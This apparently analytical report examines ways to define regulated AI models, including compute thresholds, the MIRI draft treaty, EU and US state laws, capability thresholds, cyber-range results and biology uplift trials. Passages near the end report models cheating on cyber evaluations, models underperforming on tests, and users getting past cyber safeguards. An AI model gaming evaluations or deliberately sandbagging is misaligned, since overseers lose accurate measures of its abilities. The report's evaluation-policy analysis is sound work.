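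A knife law written as a whitelist would list the legal knives, and every new design would be illegal until somebody approved it. A list of banned techniques becomes under-inclusive as it ages because it misses new dangerous methods, while a whitelist becomes over-inclusive because it blocks new harmless ones. For governments, publishing a definition of the Novichoks risked showing people which chemicals to make. A whitelist avoids this problem because it would contain only methods that the technical body had judged safe enough to permit.

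The whitelist's main drawback is the burden on ordinary research. Engineers constantly make small changes to their training methods, and inspectors would have to decide whether each change was a new method or just a new setting for an old one. This burden is easier to justify in a treaty meant to stop AI progress, like MIRI's, than in an ordinary safety law. The whitelist also needs a second definition of which training runs it covers, and MIRI's draft uses training compute for this.

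### Estimating a training run

As a formula, the rule of thumb for a language model's training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

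For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B in 2024, the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An auditor can check this figure against the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve half their top speed in practice, in which case 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about a week. If a developer reported this model but had run 10,000 H100s for three months, the auditor would want to know what the developer used them for during the rest of that time.

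The formula's result depends on which parameters are counted in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times as much and would put the model above the European Union's threshold instead of below it. A legal threshold therefore has to be based on the operations that the chips actually perform.

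A definition based on training compute also has to specify what counts as one operation. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half of a 16-bit one. The MIRI draft rules this out by counting either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

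Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring additional duties. Its provider may try to rebut this presumption. The authorities have been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

Three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law has been in effect since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the state opened a registration portal for developers in November. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), although some of the law's main duties start a year later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI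 Systems* (2026) estimates that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

New York's definition also has a functional part. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's 2025 law, applies the compute threshold only to "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A very large weather model would probably fall outside this definition. The bill also counts compute from any later fine-tuning by the developer toward the threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

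The federal government has moved away from defining models by compute. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is no longer in force. A June 2026 order instead has the National Security Agency designate models using a classified test of their cyber abilities (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026).

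Compute thresholds vary much more among treaty proposals than among current laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them, four of which included compute thresholds. The table lists these thresholds alongside those in current laws and applies each to the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Model at 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
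|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Below |
| California | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties | Below |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties | Below |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Prohibition | Below |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ | Licence above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher | Below both |
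| Scher and colleagues | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Monitoring above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher | Prohibited |

The model would be legal everywhere today, and its compute would not trigger any legal duties. Only the MIRI draft would prohibit it. The strictest proposed ban starts at a thousandth of the compute of the most permissive ones. Developers can predict very accurately whether a model will cross a threshold, but there is little agreement about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

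### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the working rules set limits on compute. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent.

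| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval, whitelisted methods and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

A run in the monitored range would need both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models of any size.

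MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes limiting capabilities directly as preferable, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The paper adds that containing a dangerous model may be impossible once somebody has trained it.

The prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not think that the most advanced models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, so the threshold is deliberately over-inclusive. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also wanted a margin for algorithms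 to improve during the one or two years it expected the agreement to take to come into effect.

The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using the published models, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

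Sixteen H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. Hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Larger groups of chips would have to be in monitored facilities, and 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Arms control treaties have used numerical limits before, including severe ones. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that navies had to scrap dozens of large warships. The negotiators knew fairly well what a 150-kiloton bomb or a battleship could do. MIRI, by contrast, acknowledges that its limit would be a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available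 when the agreement starts.

### Compute compared with chemical structure

Training compute is a weaker kind of structural definition than a chemical formula, because it describes how a developer made a model, not what the model consists of. A laboratory can determine a compound's structure from a sample without knowing who made it. An inspector who obtains a model's files can count its parameters but cannot tell how many tokens the developer trained it on. For that, the inspector needs the developer's records or evidence about the chips used in training.

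Two models trained with the same compute can also differ greatly if one developer uses carefully chosen text and modern methods and the other uses poor text and old methods.

Scaling laws link training compute to a model's ability, much as structure-activity relationships link a molecule's structure to its effects. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's prediction error on new text falls smoothly as training compute rises. They found that ten times as much compute reduced the error measure by about 11%. Developers can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to the results and predict the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

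MIRI gives two reasons why a regulator can't use such a curve to find where danger begins. First, prediction error means little by itself. An 11% reduction might or might not be enough for a model to help design a weapon, and linking errors to real abilities requires good tests, which are hard to make. Second, each curve assumes fixed algorithms and data of fixed quality, while both are improving quickly. Chemists have a similar difficulty with exceptions such as naloxone, but the relationship between compute and ability changes from year to year, unlike the relationship between a molecule's structure and its effects.

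### Checking from outside

Despite these weaknesses, compute has a combination of practical advantages that no other feature of a model has. Developers can calculate it before training, so they are unlikely to cross a threshold by accident. Because it is a number, courts and inspectors have less to interpret than they would with a phrase like "substantially similar". Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold does not affect students and small companies.

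Large training runs also need many specialised chips, which outsiders can sometimes find. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection becomes harder as facilities shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

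The next table combines their findings with the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Facility, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 4 months | About 1 day | Distinctive cooling plant |
| 1,000 | About 3 years | About 12 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 32 years | About 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

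A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be fairly easy to check, because a training run of that size takes months even at a site that satellites can usually find. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to check, because somebody could exceed it in four months with a container of chips. MIRI admits that inspectors probably cannot reliably find clusters of 16 H100s, but it thinks a high threshold would be more dangerous.

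Inspectors could also track the chips. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and their components, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

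### Better algorithms

Hooker made the best-known argument against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and concluding that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of the change comes from better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. MIRI uses a published estimate that the requirement falls about threefold a year, and says newer data suggest a much faster fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it is the original figure divided by *r*ᵗ. The table applies this formula to a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today.

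| Years from now | FLOP needed if it falls threefold a year | FLOP needed if it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

In three years, at the slower rate, training a model just at the EU's threshold today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well below MIRI's prohibition. At the faster rate, 16 H100s could train it in less than an hour by then. The faster rate seems unlikely to last three years, but one year of it would bring the model below MIRI's prohibition.

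Scher and colleagues worry that a sudden advance in AI could undermine a treaty with little warning. They say the transformer brought roughly two years' worth of progress at once. They also worry about a new kind of AI that needs few chips.

Scher and colleagues respond mainly by proposing to slow the erosion itself. Their draft agreement would restrict research into more efficient algorithms as well as large training runs, and the whitelist would help enforce that restriction. The research ban is meant to make a compute limit stable by law, as physics makes the limit on uranium enrichment stable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. But a new algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics, which is much easier to hide than a data centre. They concede that restricting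 research is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

### Distillation and further training

A developer can also get around a threshold by starting from somebody else's model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP generates 2 trillion tokens of worked answers for a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the teacher's compute. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher but may be much better than other models of its size, so its own training compute understates its ability.

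Drafters can address this by naming distillation in the definition. New York's law, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The definition in the 2026 rewrite has no such clause. Under the MIRI draft, the student would fall in the monitored range, where inspectors would see the training data and could refuse permission. A threshold also has some indirect effect on distillation, because a student model needs a teacher, but this helps little once anyone can download a powerful teacher.

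Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of the original amount according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For the model with 70 billion parameters, 1% would be 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow this with approval, since its limit for further training is 10²³ FLOP. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 1% would be 10²⁴, which the draft prohibits. The limit therefore restricts the largest existing models most, which seems sensible, but small changes that add a dangerous skill could stay under it.

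### Compute spent when a model runs

Training thresholds also don't count inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. Without any more training compute, a user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time, and the user can easily check whether an answer is right. The chance of at least one correct answer in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

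In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined three compute-based regimes, from the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that none imposed a duty that depended on inference. He suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, but a gap of that size is the difference between California's threshold and MIRI's. Ansari also points to "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools and a memory and lets it work through a long task. A company can add scaffolding years after training, without the developer's knowledge.

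Adding inference to the total would be difficult, and the definition would lose much of the predictability that makes compute attractive. Training is usually one large project, but inference consists of millions of separate requests from different customers, and the developer cannot know in advance how many there will be. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

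The computation needed for inference limits its use. Fifty attempts take fifty times the computation of one, and this recurs with each use, whereas a developer trains the model only once. Repeated attempts also help much less when users cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, which might be true of a novice following instructions for a weapon. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful as a "pre-screen" to pick out models that deserve closer attention, but is not enough by itself.

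### Revising the number

Defenders of thresholds answer many of these objections by proposing regular revision, but critics disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as developers spend more. A threshold that never changes gradually becomes over-inclusive, because it covers more models that are no longer unusual, and under-inclusive, because it misses smaller models that have become dangerous.

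The training compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is already becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new law, but in April it had not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the autumn.

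New York's procedure is slower. From January 2028, a state office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law, and the legislature would then have to pass them. The threshold will have been in effect for a year by the first report, and in that time the compute needed for a given ability may have fallen to a third or less of what it was.

The MIRI draft allows the fastest changes. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approved it. This is much quicker than the process that added the Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules, but either government could still block a lasting change. The technical body would at least be well informed, because it would test models from the monitored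 range and could see whether they were becoming more capable for their size.

Frequent revision makes a threshold less predictable. A training run planned at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under MIRI's prohibition, could become illegal before the developer's chips arrive. A treaty could let developers plan several years ahead by scheduling reductions in advance, for example by cutting the threshold to a third of its previous level every year. However, estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that any fixed schedule might soon be far too strict or far too lenient.

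Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before other parts of a verification system, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could still set a threshold low enough to cover that model, but they would have no practical way to find everyone who owned such a card.

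## Defining AI models by intended use and tested capability

A regulator that cannot enforce a compute threshold could still classify a model by the use its maker intends, or by how well it performs a dangerous task in a test. The EU AI Act classifies many AI systems by intended use. The largest AI companies' safety frameworks, which are internal policies that tie precautions to dangerous abilities, rely mainly on tests.

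### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Officials determine the purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so they don't have to guess at private intentions.

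Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The duties of providers of high-risk systems include managing risks, checking training data, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible.

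Suppose a company plans to sell a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The employment entry covers systems intended for filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the company knows before it writes any code that the program is on the list. Calling the program a "document organiser" in the manual would not help if the company advertised it as a way to make better hires. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose little risk, such as narrow procedural tasks. A program that only files applications by date might qualify, but the ranking program would not because it profiles people, and the exemption never applies to profiling.

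The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July. The new date for uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, it is 2 August 2028. The amendments kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A company designing a recruitment tool can therefore already tell that the rules will cover it, and has until December 2027 to comply.

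### When a model has no particular purpose

Defining a system by its intended purpose works for the recruitment tool because the tool has one job, and the main danger, unfair rejection, arises when it does that job. A general-purpose model can be used for many jobs, including ones its provider didn't offer it for. A manager might paste thirty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five, but the provider offered the chatbot for drafting, coding and general questions, none of which is on the list.

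The Act deals with this by transferring the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The manager's employer might then owe those duties for a model whose training data it has never seen. The original provider must normally cooperate, but not if it has clearly stated that nobody may make its system high-risk. A provider could therefore include such a statement in its terms of use and leave the employer to do most of the compliance work. It is also debatable how often the manager must use the system this way before its intended purpose has changed.

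Misuse is a more serious gap, because a model sold as a coding tutor may also be good at breaking into other people's networks. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose combining purpose with ability by sorting AI systems into three tiers, with tighter access at each higher tier. They assign a system to the highest tier that any criterion indicates. An educational system with frontier abilities therefore goes into the top tier, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands".

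The AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. This relative definition never becomes obsolete, because it moves with the best models. But it ranks models rather than measuring their danger, so a model that was among the most advanced last year could drop out of the class this year without becoming any safer.

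### Writing a capability threshold

Companies have written most of the capability thresholds now in use. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares them with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, so most use capability thresholds, since capability is easier to measure than risk and more directly related to the danger than compute is. The brief acknowledges that a capability threshold may not account for how people will use a system after its release.

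A usable threshold specifies a task, an amount of help and a type of user. "The model is dangerous in biology" specifies none of these. A better threshold might cover any model that makes a person with a science degree much more likely to produce a known dangerous virus than they would be with only the internet. The type of user matters because a model that explains basic laboratory technique helps a student but not a virologist, while one that suggests a subtle genetic change might help only the virologist.

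The table compares the wording of three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Where a company has more than one level, it shows the one a model would reach first.

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Attacks in the company's reference scenarios |
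| Help | Significant | Meaningful, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| User | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |

The three thresholds could classify the same model differently, although they look similar. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and plenty of money. A model that would help such a group, but not a student, might reach only Google DeepMind's threshold. That threshold also refers to expected harm, so it is partly a risk threshold.

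OpenAI's comparison with 2021 gives evaluators a fixed baseline. If they instead compared each new model with whatever people can already use, every model might add only a little to the one before, and none would cross the threshold however dangerous the models became. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also advise evaluators to judge increases in risk against an appropriate base case.

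"Significant", "meaningful" and "severe" have no numbers attached, so these thresholds leave about as much room for argument as "substantially similar" in the Federal Analogue Act. The companies themselves interpret these words and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research.

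### From a test result to a finding

Evaluators usually begin by dividing the route to a harm into steps. For a biological weapon, these might be choosing an agent, obtaining it, growing it and releasing it. They write tasks for each step, often substituting a harmless organism for a dangerous one. They then compare the model's scores with those of experts or of people working without the model.

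Many of these tasks are deliberately easier than the real one. If a model can't spot an error in a routine laboratory protocol, it probably can't guide a novice through a much harder procedure, and evaluators can rule out the dangerous ability. Passing the easy task proves less, because the model might still fail the real one. The company must then either run harder tests or act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In 2026 OpenAI reported that, based on preliminary evaluations of its forthcoming Astra model, "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

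A rule that covers every model whose danger nobody can rule out deliberately includes some safe models, while one limited to models with proven dangerous abilities will miss some dangerous ones, especially when the tests are poor. Company frameworks can leave the burden of proof unspecified, but a law or treaty would have to assign it, since many models will be neither proven dangerous nor shown to be safe.

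### The Zero Energy cyber range

Computer attacks are easier to test realistically than biological ones, because evaluators can build the target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

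AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones contained a route for attackers to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no intentionally planted route. The results below, for three OpenAI models, come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

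| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that they are reliable on this network. If their true success rate were below about 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

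The task was easier than a real attack because the models' cyber safeguards were off and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the models a head start. The missing defenders and the head start weaken the result as evidence about real companies. Turning off the safeguards doesn't weaken it as evidence of capability, because a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, and safeguards can fail. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests from users trying to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but some requests still succeeded.

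OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its framework, and AISI thinks its results support the rating. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the ability to plan and carry out attacks, but it covers only one simulated network, so it cannot show what a model would do against many real systems.

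Evidence about real systems is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the "Elite" category. The Critical rating is consistent with this result because a model needs to qualify in only one of the two ways. The scores also show a problem with defining thresholds by difficulty. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human difficulty labels may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

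### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can test a whole cyberattack on a cyber range because a model can carry one out by itself. Making a virus requires manual work, equipment and practice, so the danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, Götting and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The score shows that the model knows a great deal, but the test does not measure whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

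*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory, modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. Of the 77 people with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

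A trial like this captures things that a benchmark leaves out. Participants have to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers, and carry out the instructions themselves. The comparison group shows how much they could have done without the model. Thresholds that refer to help for a novice are about this difference between groups, which a score for the model alone cannot measure.

So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size could reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly a tripling of the completion rate. AI help may still have had a smaller effect. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a modest benefit.

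Trials are also slow. The laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A rule based on human trials would either delay every release by months for a new trial or rely on old trials of models that many people no longer used.

### A threshold for faster AI research

Some companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous abilities sooner than planned. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure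 was higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

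*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but on different grounds. The threshold applies if the acceleration is observed or expected, and Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

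The "expected" condition has a clear advantage, because if the threshold had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have kept arguing about whether 1.97 was close enough while its research continued to accelerate. But an expectation is a forecast, which outsiders can't check without the company's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

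Whether a model meets this threshold also depends on the company using it, because the speed of research depends on staff, chips and tools as well as AI. The same model might double the pace in one laboratory and barely change it in another. An inspector therefore could not apply the definition to model files alone, whereas a chemist can apply entry 1.A(1) to a molecule.

### Late results and changing scores

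A company can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, so the company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning that a rule restricts the model. By then, somebody could steal or leak it.

The result also depends on elicitation. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computation changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of progress. The Zero Energy figures show how much a spending limit could matter. A rule covering any model that could break into this network in most attempts for less than $200 would include GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median cost of $168. It would exclude GPT-6 Astra, at $429, although that model succeeded in every completed run. The missile rules avoid a similar problem by assuming full fuel tanks, and a capability rule could specify the computation, tools and number of attempts that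 evaluators must allow.

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may come from a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, and the test will then miss an ability the model has.

Evaluators must also decide whether one success is enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The gap is wider for harder tasks. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, as Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Its chance of succeeding all five times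 is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

The right measure of a model's capability depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a network repeatedly without being noticed needs only one success, so a threshold for cyberattacks should count the model's best result from several attempts. A novice who ruins scarce material with each mistake needs reliable advice, so the model's consistency is more relevant. Consistency also matters if the danger is an accident caused by a model that a hospital or power company relies on.

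### Tests that run out

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Zero Energy was beaten even sooner, the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer.

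A benchmark threshold can still work after models saturate the benchmark. If a score of 50% marked the start of danger, a model that scored 98% would still be classified correctly. Saturation is a problem when danger begins at a level of capability beyond what the hardest question tests. A perfect score then shows only that a model has exceeded the benchmark's range, and evaluators can't tell by how much. A treaty that named a particular benchmark would need a way to replace it, much as American officials had to keep revising their definition of a supercomputer.

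Replacement tests are becoming harder to produce. A test made up of tasks that take an expert weeks is expensive to write and check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Predictability also conflicts with resistance to gaming. If a regulator publishes its test, developers can run it themselves, but they can also train a model on similar questions or train it to do badly on them. A secret test is harder to game, but developers cannot know the result in advance. US developers face that uncertainty under the June 2026 order, which relies on a classified test of cyber ability.

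### Safety margins, repeated testing and outside evaluators

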